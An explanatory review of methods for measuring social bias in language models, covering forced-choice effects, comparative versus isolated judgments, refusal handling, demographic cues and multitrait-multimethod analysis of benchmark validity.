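A high score may reflect only a weak association, because the list contains two obvious kinds of word and offers two names, which encourages sorting. GPT-4's average score for gender and power was 0.155 over 50 lists, with an interval from −0.115 to 0.426. An interval that wide implies a standard deviation of at least 0.95, which is possible only if almost every list scored close to 1 or −1. GPT-4 apparently gave nearly all the powerful words to one name and nearly all the powerless words to the other each time, and the man got the powerful ones in about 29 of the 50 lists. The association affected only which name got which group. A score near 1 therefore shows that the model consistently sorted the words in the stereotypical direction, but a slight preference could be enough to produce that consistency.

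### From word lists to decisions

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the associations carried over to decisions. In one prompt, the model invents profiles for Julia and Ben, a married couple who will each run a workshop, and then suggests who should run the wedding workshop and who should run the management workshop. Without bias, half of the decisions should follow the stereotype. If each decision counts as 0 or 1, the published test statistic implies that about 61 per cent did across all the models and topics.

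GPT-4 did the word assignment and then made the decision within a single prompt, so that the two measures could be linked. A rise of one point in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68 (95 per cent interval 2.12 to 3.38). If a model with a score of 0 discriminated half the time, one with a score of 1 would do so about 73 per cent of the time. Scores from word vectors predicted the decisions less well, although the vectors came from a separate OpenAI model because GPT-4's own are not public.

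This is evidence of predictive validity, but the setup favors a positive result. GPT-4 had just written "Ben" beside "office" and "Julia" beside "wedding", so it might give Ben the management workshop only because that is consistent with its earlier text. The decisions also closely resemble the word lists in content, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may limit the decisions' ecological validity. A stricter test would run the two tasks in separate conversations and compare the results across many models.

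The direct and indirect tests also differ in their answer options. BBQ lets a model answer that there is not enough information, and the 70 decisions concern one person at a time, whereas word assignment requires a choice between two people. Either the directness or the answer options could therefore explain why GPT-4 passed one kind of test and failed the other.

### Mentioning gender and giving instructions

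*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* varies the wording more systematically. The researchers gave six open models of about 7 to 32 billion parameters four task formats: continuing a sentence, naming the first word that comes to mind, choosing a word from a list and choosing a sentence from a list. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an instruction. In the plainest version of the first task, the prompt was a statement such as "There is a person with long hair", and the researchers recorded which pronoun the model predicted next. A second version added an instruction to complete the description, and a third also told the model to infer the person's gender. The two list formats always need an instruction, so only the mention of gender varied in those.

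To compare two versions, they used the distance between the shares of "he", "she" and "they":

distance = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

If the pronoun shares go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. A distance of 0 means the shares did not change, and 1 means the two versions have no pronouns in common.

For most models the average distance was about 0.5. Mentioning gender usually had more effect than giving an instruction, with averages of around 0.6, though Llama 3.1 8B was an exception. (The paper interprets 0.5 as meaning that the pronoun changed in about half of the cases. Strictly, half of the probability moved on average, which could also happen if every case changed by a moderate amount.)

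Prompts that looked more like a bias test consistently made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. The shift for "she" was 0.11 higher than the shift for "he", and the shift for "they" was 0.25 higher than the shift for "he". If these are changes in three shares that always add up to 1, "he" fell by about 0.12, "they" rose by about 0.13 and "she" barely changed.

Some of this may come from the answer options. In the printed multiple-choice prompts, the version without gender offers "He", "The", "That", "Rabbit" and "She", while the version with gender replaces "She" with "They". If the researchers used the lists as printed, "they" was bound to be chosen more often in the version with gender, because the other version did not offer it. The answer options do not explain the results in the other formats. But inferring someone's gender is also a different task from completing a description,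 so different answers do not necessarily indicate instability.

The study also uses physical attributes, such as having a moustache or long hair, rather than occupations. A moustache is good evidence that someone is a man, so choosing "he" for that person is hardly a stereotype. The results therefore don't show how much "they" would gain for surgeons or nurses.

The researchers compare the pattern to demand characteristics in psychology, where participants work out a study's purpose and adjust their behaviour. They do not claim that the models recognise a test. A simpler explanation is that text about gender bias tends to use neutral pronouns, so a prompt that resembles such text makes neutral pronouns more likely.

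The researchers also added gender cues to two existing benchmarks, one of which was P-AT, which turns WEAT into questions about whether women or men prefer a subject. When the questions began with "Gender Bias Test:", all four sizes of the Flan-T5 model scored lower on both sets of questions, and one size's score fell from 0.42 to −0.10. But the answers also became less varied, in one case falling from 0.65 to 0.13 on the benchmark's entropy measure. This suggests that the models were naming the same gender for nearly every subject. P-AT would score that as less bias for the same reason that WEAT does not detect a lean toward one gender shared by all occupations.

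### Why forced choice exaggerates, and when it hides

In the earlier surgeon example, always taking the most likely word turned a 60 per cent probability of "he" into "he" every time. This increased the lean towards men from 20 percentage points to 100. A researcher who counted the answers would therefore report five times as much bias as one who read the probabilities.

Forced choice can also exaggerate the effect of wording. If rephrasing the prompt lowers the probability of "he" from 0.55 to 0.45, the probability changes by only 0.10, but every answer flips from "he" to "she". *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* found that the same prompt changes affected the models' choices more than their probabilities.

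Rephrasing a prompt can also change the probabilities substantially without changing the answers. If it lowers the probability of "he" from 0.95 to 0.55, a model that always gives the most likely answer still answers "he" every time. A researcher who looked only at the answers would conclude that the wording made no difference. Sampling at a normal temperature weakens both this effect and its opposite, in which a small change in probability flips the answer, but it removes them only if the temperature is 1 and the model may use any word.

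### Judging people singly or against each other

Asking a model to choose between two people also magnifies small preferences. If a model internally scores James at 71 and Mary at 70 for a teaching post, and recommends hiring anyone above 60, it will recommend both when asked about each separately. When asked to pick one, it will pick James every time his score is higher.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, tested this on 19 open models by rewriting existing benchmarks in both forms. The isolated form asks a yes-or-no question about one person or sentence. The comparative form offers two and requires the model to choose A or B. Each model answered every prompt 25 times, and the researchers reversed the order of the options to cancel out any preference for A or B. The comparative score is the share of choices for one side minus the share for the other.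 The isolated score uses the share of yes answers for each side:

isolated score = (yes for first − yes for second) / (yes for first + yes for second)

The table shows the absolute gender scores of one of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, with and without an instruction to reason step by step before answering. The isolated scores were derived from the differences that Marcuzzi and colleagues report.

| Question | Comparative, with reasoning | Isolated, with reasoning | Comparative, without | Isolated, without |
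|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentence is odder? (StereoSet) | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Which sentence is odder? (RedditBias) | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Who fits the description? (ambiguous BBQ) | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Who should get the benefit? (DiscrimEvalGen) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Who wrote the toxic sentence? (DecodingTrust) | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

With written reasoning, comparing people produced a larger score than considering them separately on every benchmark, and most of the other models showed the same pattern. The bias sometimes favoured women. On DiscrimEvalGen, where being chosen is always an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B picked the woman about 88 per cent of the time when comparing people but showed no preference when considering them separately. On BBQ, the same model leaned towards the stereotypical answer. The hiring audits suggested the same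 combination of a general preference for women and particular stereotypes.

Marcuzzi and colleagues argue that comparison reveals bias that isolated questions conceal, and they criticise Bai and colleagues for dismissing direct benchmarks too early. Their results show that a direct question can bring out strong preferences when the model has to choose. The results are less convincing as evidence that isolated questions make models treat people more equally, because a yes-or-no answer may be too coarse. If a model answers yes for 95 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women, the isolated score is only 0.03. When yes is rare, the same formula inflates small differences, so rates of 2 per cent and 1 per cent give 0.33.

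The highest scores also need careful interpretation. StereoSet and RedditBias normally compare the probabilities of two sentences, but here the model picks the sentence that is more odd or unusual. Male nurses are less common than female nurses, so a model could pick the sentence about a male nurse based on workforce figures, without preferring women for the job.

Bai and colleagues had already tested both forms on GPT-4 and found less bias when the model judged one person at a time. But the improvement was uneven. For unfavourable roles, the average yes-to-no ratio was 0.85 for members of marginalised groups and 0.59 for everyone else.

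The gap between the two forms nearly disappeared when the text contained the answer. On full-context BBQ and on WinoBias, which concerns occupations, the models mostly identified the right person with either form. Whether comparison matters for a hiring model may therefore depend on how clearly the CVs distinguish the candidates. An employer with one vacancy and two similar applicants must compare them, and an audit that rates each CV alone would not show how the model behaves in that comparison.

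### Written reasoning

In experiments by Marcuzzi and colleagues, having models reason before answering usually made comparative bias scores larger and more consistent across 54 versions of the prompt. For Llama 3.1 70B, the score on RedditBias was 0.75 with reasoning and 0.22 without it. Reasoning had little effect on most isolated scores.

The researchers think reasoning leads a model to justify and strengthen a preference, and they favour this explanation. But the test without reasoning limited each answer to five tokens, and low scores there can have other causes. A model scores exactly 0 if it always answers "A", because the researchers average over both orders of the options, or if none of its answers are usable. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored between 0.10 and 0.85 on the five benchmarks with reasoning and between −0.03 and 0.02 without it. A failure to answer properly would produce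 similar scores near 0, so the comparison may exaggerate how much bias the reasoning added.

Some models wrote in their reasoning that they were choosing at random, but chose the same person again when the options were swapped. Telling a model to answer randomly did not reliably prevent bias. With that instruction, Llama 3.1 70B still scored 0.28 on BBQ, though Qwen 3.6, the newest model in the main group, scored only 0.04.

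### Neutral answers and refusals

A bias score usually depends on the answers a model gives, so the way refusals are counted can change the result. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 requests to match a man and a woman to two jobs, and follows the stereotype in 30 of the other 40. It gave a stereotypical answer to 30 per cent of the requests, but 75 per cent of its answers were stereotypical. The first figure is more relevant to how often users will see a stereotype, and the second to how the model behaves when it answers. A researcher who counted every refusal as a fair answer would make the model look less biased just because it often refused.

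In the decision task by Bai and colleagues, models refused about 20 per cent of the time. The paper reports a refusal rate of 0 per cent for word assignment, but the supplement leaves some scores blank because a model would not respond, including those of all three Llama 2 chat models for sexual orientation.

Marcuzzi and colleagues added "Prefer not to answer" as a third option. On ambiguous BBQ questions about gender in the comparative form, their ten main models chose it between 80 and 99.7 per cent of the time. The absolute score for BBQ fell by more than 5 percentage points in nine of the ten models, including a fall from 34.2 to 5.4 for Qwen 3.6. This does not fit well with their conclusion that the option hardly changes the preferences in the remaining answers.

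That fall does not establish a change of preference, because the score mixes the tendency to abstain with the preference among actual choices, which the third option was supposed to separate. Whenever a model gave only neutral or invalid answers to a prompt, the researchers recorded an equal preference for both sides. A model that abstains 99 per cent of the time will have many such prompts, and these pull its score towards 0.

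Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, measure bias separately from the ability to give a valid answer. The first stage estimates the probability that a model gives a valid answer, and the second estimates bias using only the valid answers. Both stages account for some words being harder for models than others.

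They applied this to a version of the Implicit Association Test that is closer to the human test than word assignment is. The model sees a word such as "salary" and chooses between two pairs of categories. The pairs are male/career and female/family in the stereotypical round, and male/family and female/career in the other. For "salary", the correct choice in both rounds is the pair that includes "career". If an association between men and careers interferes with the choice, accuracy should be lower in the second round. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals.

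| Model | Gender and career | Gender and science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6 (2.6 to 17.3) | 2.0 (0.3 to 5.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 (0.2 to 4.9) | 0.2 (−0.2 to 1.1) |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 (−0.3 to 1.7) | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.7) |

Each round had 80 words, so the largest effect amounts to about seven extra mistakes. The models gave valid answers more than 98 per cent of the time, so refusals could not have caused the differences. The first stage therefore had few refusals to handle, and the method would be more useful on the decision prompts that models often refuse.

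Cohen and Kincaid conclude that modern systems can largely avoid this kind of interference. That is true of performance on their task, but it is weak evidence that GPT-5 has no gender-career association. Cohen and Kincaid also say that an absence of interference does not prove neutrality. Like WinoBias, the task has a correct answer, so an association may never cause a mistake. Psychologists measure response times partly because accuracy alone would reveal so little. GPT-5 could do well on this task and still give Ben all the office words in a word-assignment prompt.

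Separating refusals limits the second stage to the requests that a model accepted. If the model refuses the requests most likely to produce a stereotype, its remaining answers will look fairer than the missing ones would have.

### Names, dialects and labels

Researchers also have to choose how a prompt indicates a person's demographic group. A study of gender may use names, pronouns or the words "man" and "woman", and usually treats these cues as interchangeable. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this assumption with 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks for advice about health, law or a starting salary. They signalled the user's race and gender through a first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and race also through dialect. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2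 7B and GPT-5.2.

For each prompt, the study measured how far a signal of race or gender moved the model's answer from the one it gave without the signal. Two different lists of names for the same racial group moved the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. The shifts caused by names and by explicit labels correlated at about 0.84. Shifts caused by earlier conversations correlated with those from other kinds of signal at about 0.7, and shifts caused by dialect did so at about 0.49. The pattern for gender was similar.

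Even these correlations may overstate how closely the signals agree. Every shift is measured from the same starting answer, so chance variation in that answer raises all the correlations. If the answers varied independently and by equal amounts, two unrelated signals would still correlate at 0.5. The comparison between correlations is more reliable, and it shows that how a prompt conveyed race mattered more than which race it conveyed. Signals of the same type for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98, while different types of signal for the same group correlated at about 0.66.

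The direction of bias also depended on the signal. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals of gender gave opposite results, one favouring men and the other women, with intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of race. Salary advice, the topic closest to occupations, showed this reversal for gender in all three models. But many of the ratios were close to parity, and with so many prompts even tiny differences can be statistically clear. An audit using a single signal would have found a different direction of gender bias from the majority of signals 22.6 per cent of the time.

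Part of the reason is that models often fail to detect some signals. When the researchers asked the models to guess the user's race, Llama 3.1 identified Black users in 99.4 per cent of cases with an explicit label but in no more than 11.2 per cent with a name. If an audit finds equal treatment across names, the model may not have detected the difference between the groups. Signals also carry other information. A name can suggest social class, and dialect changes the wording of the whole request. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the advice of either of the other two models.

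Names probably signal gender more clearly than race, so unclear signals may be a smaller problem for gender-occupation association. But if a model links "surgeon" with John more than with Emily, the researcher still has to rule out that it is responding to some other difference between the names. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic signals and reporting the result for each one, because an average could hide results that point in opposite directions.

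## How can the bias be separated from the method used to measure it?

Researchers can separate a bias from the method used to measure it by measuring several biases with several methods and comparing the correlations between scores. A single score reflects both. If a model scores high for gender bias on a question-answering test, the cause could be gender bias or a way of answering questions that would raise its score for any bias. For this reason, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called every psychological test a "trait-method unit". Recent studies suggest that method effects, the variation in scores that comes from the method, are large in bias benchmarks. A model's gender bias score often agrees better with its racial bias score on the same test than with its gender bias score on a different one.

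### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Suppose researchers measure gender bias and racial bias in 50 models, using both question answering and free generation for each bias. Every model gets four scores, which gives six pairwise correlations across the models. The table shows invented values for two extreme cases.

| Scores compared | What they share | If the biases drive the scores | If the methods do |
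|---|---|---|---|
| Gender by questions, gender by generation | Bias | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Race by questions, race by generation | Bias | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Gender by questions, race by questions | Method | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Gender by generation, race by generation | Method | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Gender by questions, race by generation | Neither | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Race by questions, gender by generation | Neither | 0.15 | 0.10 |

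The other rows are hard to interpret without the last two. Gender bias and racial bias may really go together, for example because the same post-training reduces both. They would then correlate within a single task even if the method had no effect, but they would also correlate across tasks, which a method effect would not produce.

A simple model makes this precise. Suppose that a share b of the variance in each score comes from the bias, a share m comes from the method, and the rest is noise. Suppose also that gender bias and racial bias correlate at r, and that the two methods are unrelated to each other and to the biases. The expected correlations are:

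- same bias, different method: b
- different bias, same method: b × r + m
- different bias, different method: b × r

If b is 0.3, m is 0.5 and r is 0.4, these come to 0.30, 0.62 and 0.12. Subtracting 0.12 from 0.62 gives the method's share, 0.5. Campbell and Fiske estimated method effects with the same kind of comparison.

For convergent validity, they required a substantial correlation between different methods of measuring the same trait. For discriminant validity, that correlation also had to be higher than the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method, and higher than those between different traits measured by the same method. Finally, the traits had to correlate with each other in a similar pattern whichever method was used. This last check is informative only with three or more traits.

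Few psychological tests of the time met these standards. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but ratings of a trait correlated with word-association scores for the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are also honest, when the raters may just have had a general impression of each child.

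Campbell and Fiske treated the difference between methods as a matter of degree. They took agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability and agreement between very different ones as evidence of validity. Comparing two wordings of the same question is therefore a much weaker test of validity than comparing sentence completion with CV rating. What counts as a method effect also depends on the researcher's purpose. A tendency to agree with any statement distorts a questionnaire about prejudice, but for a researcher studying that tendency, it is the trait being measured.

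Psychologists now often fit a statistical model that divides each score into trait, method and error. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that these models often fail to reach a solution and that researchers disagree about how to specify them. It proposes returning to the original comparisons, using correlations between traits that are each estimated from several indicators. These comparisons are simple enough to apply to language models, provided that enough models have been tested on enough benchmarks.

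### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Desai and colleagues collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each benchmark's creators say it measures, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. The models came from 31 families, and the open ones ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters.

They could not build a full matrix because nobody designed these benchmarks to measure every concept by every method, so they compared the average correlation between benchmarks of the same concept with the average between benchmarks of different concepts. They first dropped four benchmarks on which the best models scored barely higher than the median model, and four others that mainly measured whether models used the required answer format. The prompt for one of these others asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions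 needed two, and 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, the average correlation between benchmarks of the same concept was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. But capability benchmarks agreed just as well when their concepts differed, so the capability labels other than summarisation ("reasoning", "knowledge" and "comprehension") do not seem to refer to separate abilities. Many bias benchmarks, by contrast, barely agreed with each other.

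Rankings use only one score per model and benchmark, so Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers. They used item response theory, which estimates a latent trait θ for each model and a difficulty d for each question:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − d)))

A model whose θ equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, and one whose θ is a point higher has a 73 per cent chance. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted one version that gives a model the same θ on both and another that gives it a separate θ for each. They then used both versions to predict answers they had held back. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, using separate values should hardly improve the predictions.

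The predictions were scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate values raised the AUC by 0.012 on average for capability benchmarks of the same concept and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks. The largest gain, 0.062, was for tests of whether models refuse harmful requests paired with tests of whether they refuse harmless ones. Models that do well on one of these kinds of test tend to do badly on the other.

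These results are consistent with the rankings, but the differences are small and provide little evidence about bias in particular. The method requires answers that are either right or wrong, and only three bias benchmarks met this requirement.

### Grouping by design

Several bias benchmarks score gender and race separately, which allows a comparison closer to the original matrix. If the scores measured gender bias and racial bias, BBQ's gender score should correlate more strongly with the gender score from DecodingTrust, another benchmark, than with BBQ's own racial score. Desai and colleagues found instead that the average correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

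The average correlation within a benchmark exceeded the average between different benchmarks for the same group by so much that the latter was at most 0.28, since no correlation can exceed 1. A general prejudice that all the benchmarks detect is therefore unlikely to explain why scores within a benchmark agree, because it would also make scores agree between benchmarks. The gap between the two averages was 0.66 among models released before October 2024 and 0.78 among later ones, so old models are not responsible for it.

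However, the benchmarks also define gender bias differently. BBQ tests whether a model relies on a stereotype to answer a question. The fairness test in DecodingTrust has the model predict whether a person with a given age, education, race and gender earns more than $50,000, and compares the predictions for different groups. The low correlation could therefore come from differences in construct, method or both.

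The researchers also tested whether the scoring format matters more than the concept being measured. Using benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they predicted the correlation between each pair from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by another language model), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between grading by a model and all other scoring, the coefficient rose to 0.526 for format and fell to −0.058 for concept.

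This second result is weaker than it looks, because every model-graded benchmark in the comparison measures refusal. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks count as different concepts with the same format, and they correlate well, as capability benchmarks generally do. The calculation treats that agreement as an effect of format, though it could come from general ability. One refusal benchmark that uses multiple-choice questions provides more persuasive evidence, because its ranking of the models is closer to the rankings from other multiple-choice tests than to those from other refusal tests.

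### BBQ accuracy and general ability

Desai and colleagues test whether a benchmark fits better when assigned to another concept. For BBQ accuracy, they average the absolute values of its correlations with the reasoning benchmarks and subtract the same average for the other bias benchmarks. The result is the difference of 0.15 given earlier, which is positive and so means that BBQ accuracy fits better with reasoning than with bias.

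This is unsurprising because their BBQ accuracy averages the ambiguous questions with the full-context ones, and a model that reads well can answer the full-context questions correctly whatever associations it has.

The DecodingTrust test had a similar problem. It correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, by 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24), but ability seems to affect it in the opposite direction. A model that knows more about income inequality may predict larger gaps between groups and so get a worse fairness score. The two benchmarks could therefore rank equally biased models in opposite orders, with more capable models looking less biased on BBQ and more biased on DecodingTrust.

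As a check, the researchers applied the same procedure to OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. OR-Bench fitted its own concept far better than any of the three capabilities they tried, with differences between −0.62 and −0.52, so the procedure does not simply reassign every benchmark to ability.

The test is good evidence that ability contaminates BBQ accuracy, but it leaves open how much of the score still reflects bias. Reasoning benchmarks correlate with each other, so any score that depends partly on ability will correlate with most of them. Bias benchmarks do not correlate consistently with each other, so no score can correlate strongly with all of them, however well it measures bias. The DecodingTrust result needs more caution because the researchers chose that hypothesis after seeing the same correlations they used to test it, whereas the BBQ hypothesis came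 from earlier work.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not remove general ability as a common cause. If two scores each correlate at 0.8 with ability and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.64. The researchers suggest subtracting the main component that all the benchmarks share before comparing them. This would help but could also remove real differences in bias. If the most capable models have also had the most careful post-training, ability and low bias will be correlated, and no correction based on these scores alone can separate them.

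They also warn that benchmark creators often describe their concepts too vaguely to show whether a weak correlation comes from a failure of measurement or a disagreement about meaning. Some concepts may have parts that need not correlate at all. They excluded the word-association test by Bai and colleagues because it had no licence that allowed its use, and BOLD, which tests generated text, because it did not separate the models well enough. The final set of benchmarks therefore omits two of the kinds of probe that disagree most with question answering.

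### Bias tests in system cards

The problem with BBQ matters because developers rely on it. Companies often release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and risks. Desai and colleagues checked 11 major releases from April 2025 to March 2026 for the benchmarks in their collection. Three used BBQ accuracy: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was the only bias benchmark for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6, while Opus 4.6 had one other.

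BBQ was still in use in September 2026. The bias and integrity section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers political even-handedness, BBQ and elections, and only BBQ concerns stereotypes about social groups. The opening sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover harmful requests, users under 18, image inputs and attempts to get around the model's safeguards, but contain no test of social bias.

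An improvement in BBQ accuracy from one release to the next is hard to interpret because new models usually reason better than old ones. The BBQ bias score is more relevant, but in ambiguous contexts it cannot exceed the error rate, so it also tends to shrink as accuracy rises. A developer could learn more by also reporting results from a probe with no correct answer, such as word assignment or story writing.

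### Two biases and three tasks in vision-language models

Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, came closer to a full matrix by measuring gender and racial bias in the same three tasks across 20 models that accept images. Each prompt included a photograph of a face, presented as the user's own, and a request unrelated to the photograph. Earlier benchmarks asked models to judge the person in the picture, and five recent models refused between 35 and 100 per cent of a sample of those prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. The same five models refused none of the new prompts.

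The models wrote a story about an imaginary person, explained a technical term or answered exam questions. The researchers then measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much the characters, the difficulty of the explanations or the accuracy of the answers varied with the user's gender or race. The stories followed a familiar occupational pattern, with more mechanics for male users and more nurses for female users. Scores averaged 27.2 for stories, 4.7 for explanations and 1.5 for exams, but they are hard to compare because their units differ.

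A model's bias in one task hardly predicted its bias in another, with correlations between tasks ranging from −0.11 to 0.21. For example, InternVL3.5-14B had the highest gender bias score in the stories (48.0) but one of the lower scores in the explanations (2.9). Gender and racial bias were more strongly correlated within each task, at 0.49 for stories, 0.60 for explanations and 0.93 for exams.

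Hirota and colleagues conclude that biases against different groups are connected and that developers should reduce them together. Their published scores allow a stricter test, because they are enough to calculate the whole matrix for stories and explanations, including the pairs that share neither bias nor task.

| Scores compared | What they share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in stories, gender in explanations | Bias | −0.11 |
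| Race in stories, race in explanations | Bias | 0.18 |
| Gender in stories, race in stories | Task | 0.49 |
| Gender in explanations, race in explanations | Task | 0.60 |
| Gender in stories, race in explanations | Neither | −0.06 |
| Race in stories, gender in explanations | Neither | 0.07 |

This looks much more like the invented case in which methods drive the scores. If a general prejudice connected the two biases, models with high gender scores in the stories should also have had high racial scores in the explanations, but they did not. Something specific to each task seems to raise or lower both a model's gender and racial scores on that task.

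One possible explanation for the correlation between gender and race bias is chance. The scores ignore the direction of differences, so chance inflates them, as it does the neutrality metric. A model that writes more varied stories will show larger accidental differences between any two sets of users, whether they differ by gender or by race. For the exams, another possible explanation is ability. Models with higher accuracy on MMMU, a general benchmark for vision-language models, had lower exam bias, with correlations of −0.81 for gender and −0.84 for race. These relationships with accuracy would alone produce a correlation of about 0.68 between the two biases, which is much but not all of the observed 0.93.

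The six correlations are also uncertain because they come from only 20 models. The 0.60 correlation for explanations depends on two models, InternVL3-14B and Gemma3-27B, which scored highest on both biases, and it falls to −0.19 without them. With a sample this small, a correlation of 0.2 between tasks is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so the study cannot rule out a moderate relationship.

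### The same statements in different tasks

When two benchmarks disagree, they usually differ in content as well as task. *BiAxisBias* removes most of the difference in content by using the same 200 stereotypes for every task, 20 in each of ten categories, including gender. The researchers turned each stereotype into questions in the style of four existing benchmarks: CLEAR-Bias, BBQ, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered all the questions. A model's score is the share of its answers that match the stereotype.

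The eight models form 28 pairs, and in nine of these the model that looked more biased in one style looked less biased in another. For example, GPT-5.4 gave stereotypical answers 6.75 percentage points less often than Llama 3 70B in the BBQ style, but 24 points more often in the CrowS-Pairs style. In five of the nine pairs, the 95 per cent intervals for the difference between the models lay on opposite sides of zero in at least two styles. The other four reversals could be due to chance.

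The styles also fell into two groups. The CLEAR-Bias and CrowS-Pairs versions ordered eight of the 28 pairs differently, while the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs versions differed on only two. In these last two versions, the model is asked to choose the more coherent or natural text. As with the earlier questions about odd sentences, the choice need not mean the model agrees with the stereotype.

The models' written explanations support this distinction. Three language models judged whether the explanation for each answer endorsed the stereotype. In 31.2 per cent of responses, the chosen answer matched the stereotype but the explanation did not endorse it. The opposite happened in only 3.0 per cent. Forced choice may explain some of these mismatches, because the BBQ-style questions did not offer "unknown" as an answer.

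Rewording the question changed the ranking of models less than changing the task did. The researchers asked models whether they agreed with each statement, using five equivalent wordings such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" Each model's score varied by 5 to 14 points across the wordings. However, four of the wordings each reversed at most one pair of models relative to the combined ranking, and the fifth reversed four pairs. A researcher who tested only different wordings would therefore have found the ranking fairly reliable, and could have missed how much it depended on the task.

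Part of the variation between wordings was not due to the wording. On a smaller set of statements, 6.3 per cent of answers changed at least once when the researchers asked the identical question three times, compared with 10.5 per cent when they used three different wordings.

### Generalizability theory and the average over conditions

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, treats a score as one observation from a larger set that the researcher could have made. The set might include other statements, wordings, tasks and roles for the model to play. The researcher must say what belongs to the set, and the average over all of it is the universe score. The theory then estimates how much each source of variation contributes to the difference between an observed score and the universe score. In its simplest form:

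score = overall average + model effect + condition effect + interaction of model and condition + error

The condition effect does not change how models rank. If asking in an angry tone raises every model's score by 10 points, the order stays the same. The interaction reverses pairs such as GPT-5.4 and Llama 3 70B because it changes some models' scores more than others'. Adding more statements under the same condition does not reduce the interaction. If it typically moves a model's score by 12 points, a test with one condition will be off by about that much even with a million statements. Averaging over nine randomly chosen conditions reduces the typical error to 4 points, because the error is divided by the square root of the number of conditions.

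*BiAxisBias* applies this reasoning without fitting the full statistical model. The researchers chose 18 conditions that varied the task, the role given to the model, the source of the belief and the emotional tone, and wrote 20 templates for each. They used the average over all 360 templates as the reference. They then used the recorded answers to simulate 10,000 smaller audits, each limited to 200 responses per model.

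| How the audit used its 200 responses | Average error in points | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 statements with one template | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| Random combinations of statement and template | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| Responses spread over all 18 conditions | 1.75 | 5.5% |

Broad sampling greatly improved the estimate without requiring more responses. Deliberately covering every condition was hardly better than choosing at random. An unlucky choice of template can also produce a much larger error than the average for one template suggests. In the worst 2.5 per cent of the simulated audits, the error exceeded 51 points. These results are a strong practical argument against using a single prompt, even for a researcher with very little computing power.

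However, the errors are distances from the average over the same 360 templates, not from a true amount of bias. A random sample from a pool will get close to the pool's average whether or not that average is a valid measure of bias. The researchers call this average a finite reference and say it is neither a true score nor an estimate of bias in actual use.

The choice of conditions also determines how much each kind of task counts towards the average. Of the 18 conditions, 15 test whether the model agrees with a statement and differ only in role, source or tone. The other three use sentence completion, a choice between two people and a rating scale. Suppose model A gives stereotypical answers 10 per cent of the time in the 15 agreement conditions and 40 per cent in the other three, while model B gives them 20 per cent of the time in every condition. Averaged over the 18 conditions, A scores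 15 per cent and B 20 per cent, so A looks less biased. If the four kinds of task count equally, A's average rises to 32.5 per cent and B's stays at 20, so A looks more biased. Generalizability theory cannot determine which weighting is right, because the researcher has to define the set of conditions before applying it.

Averaging also does not remove the effects of features that all the conditions share. All 18 are in English and require a choice from fixed options, so if forced choice exaggerates a model's bias, it does so in every template and the average is exaggerated too. Researchers would have to compare these results with those from a method without forced choice, such as free generation, to detect that effect.

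## What does a low correlation between two probes prove?

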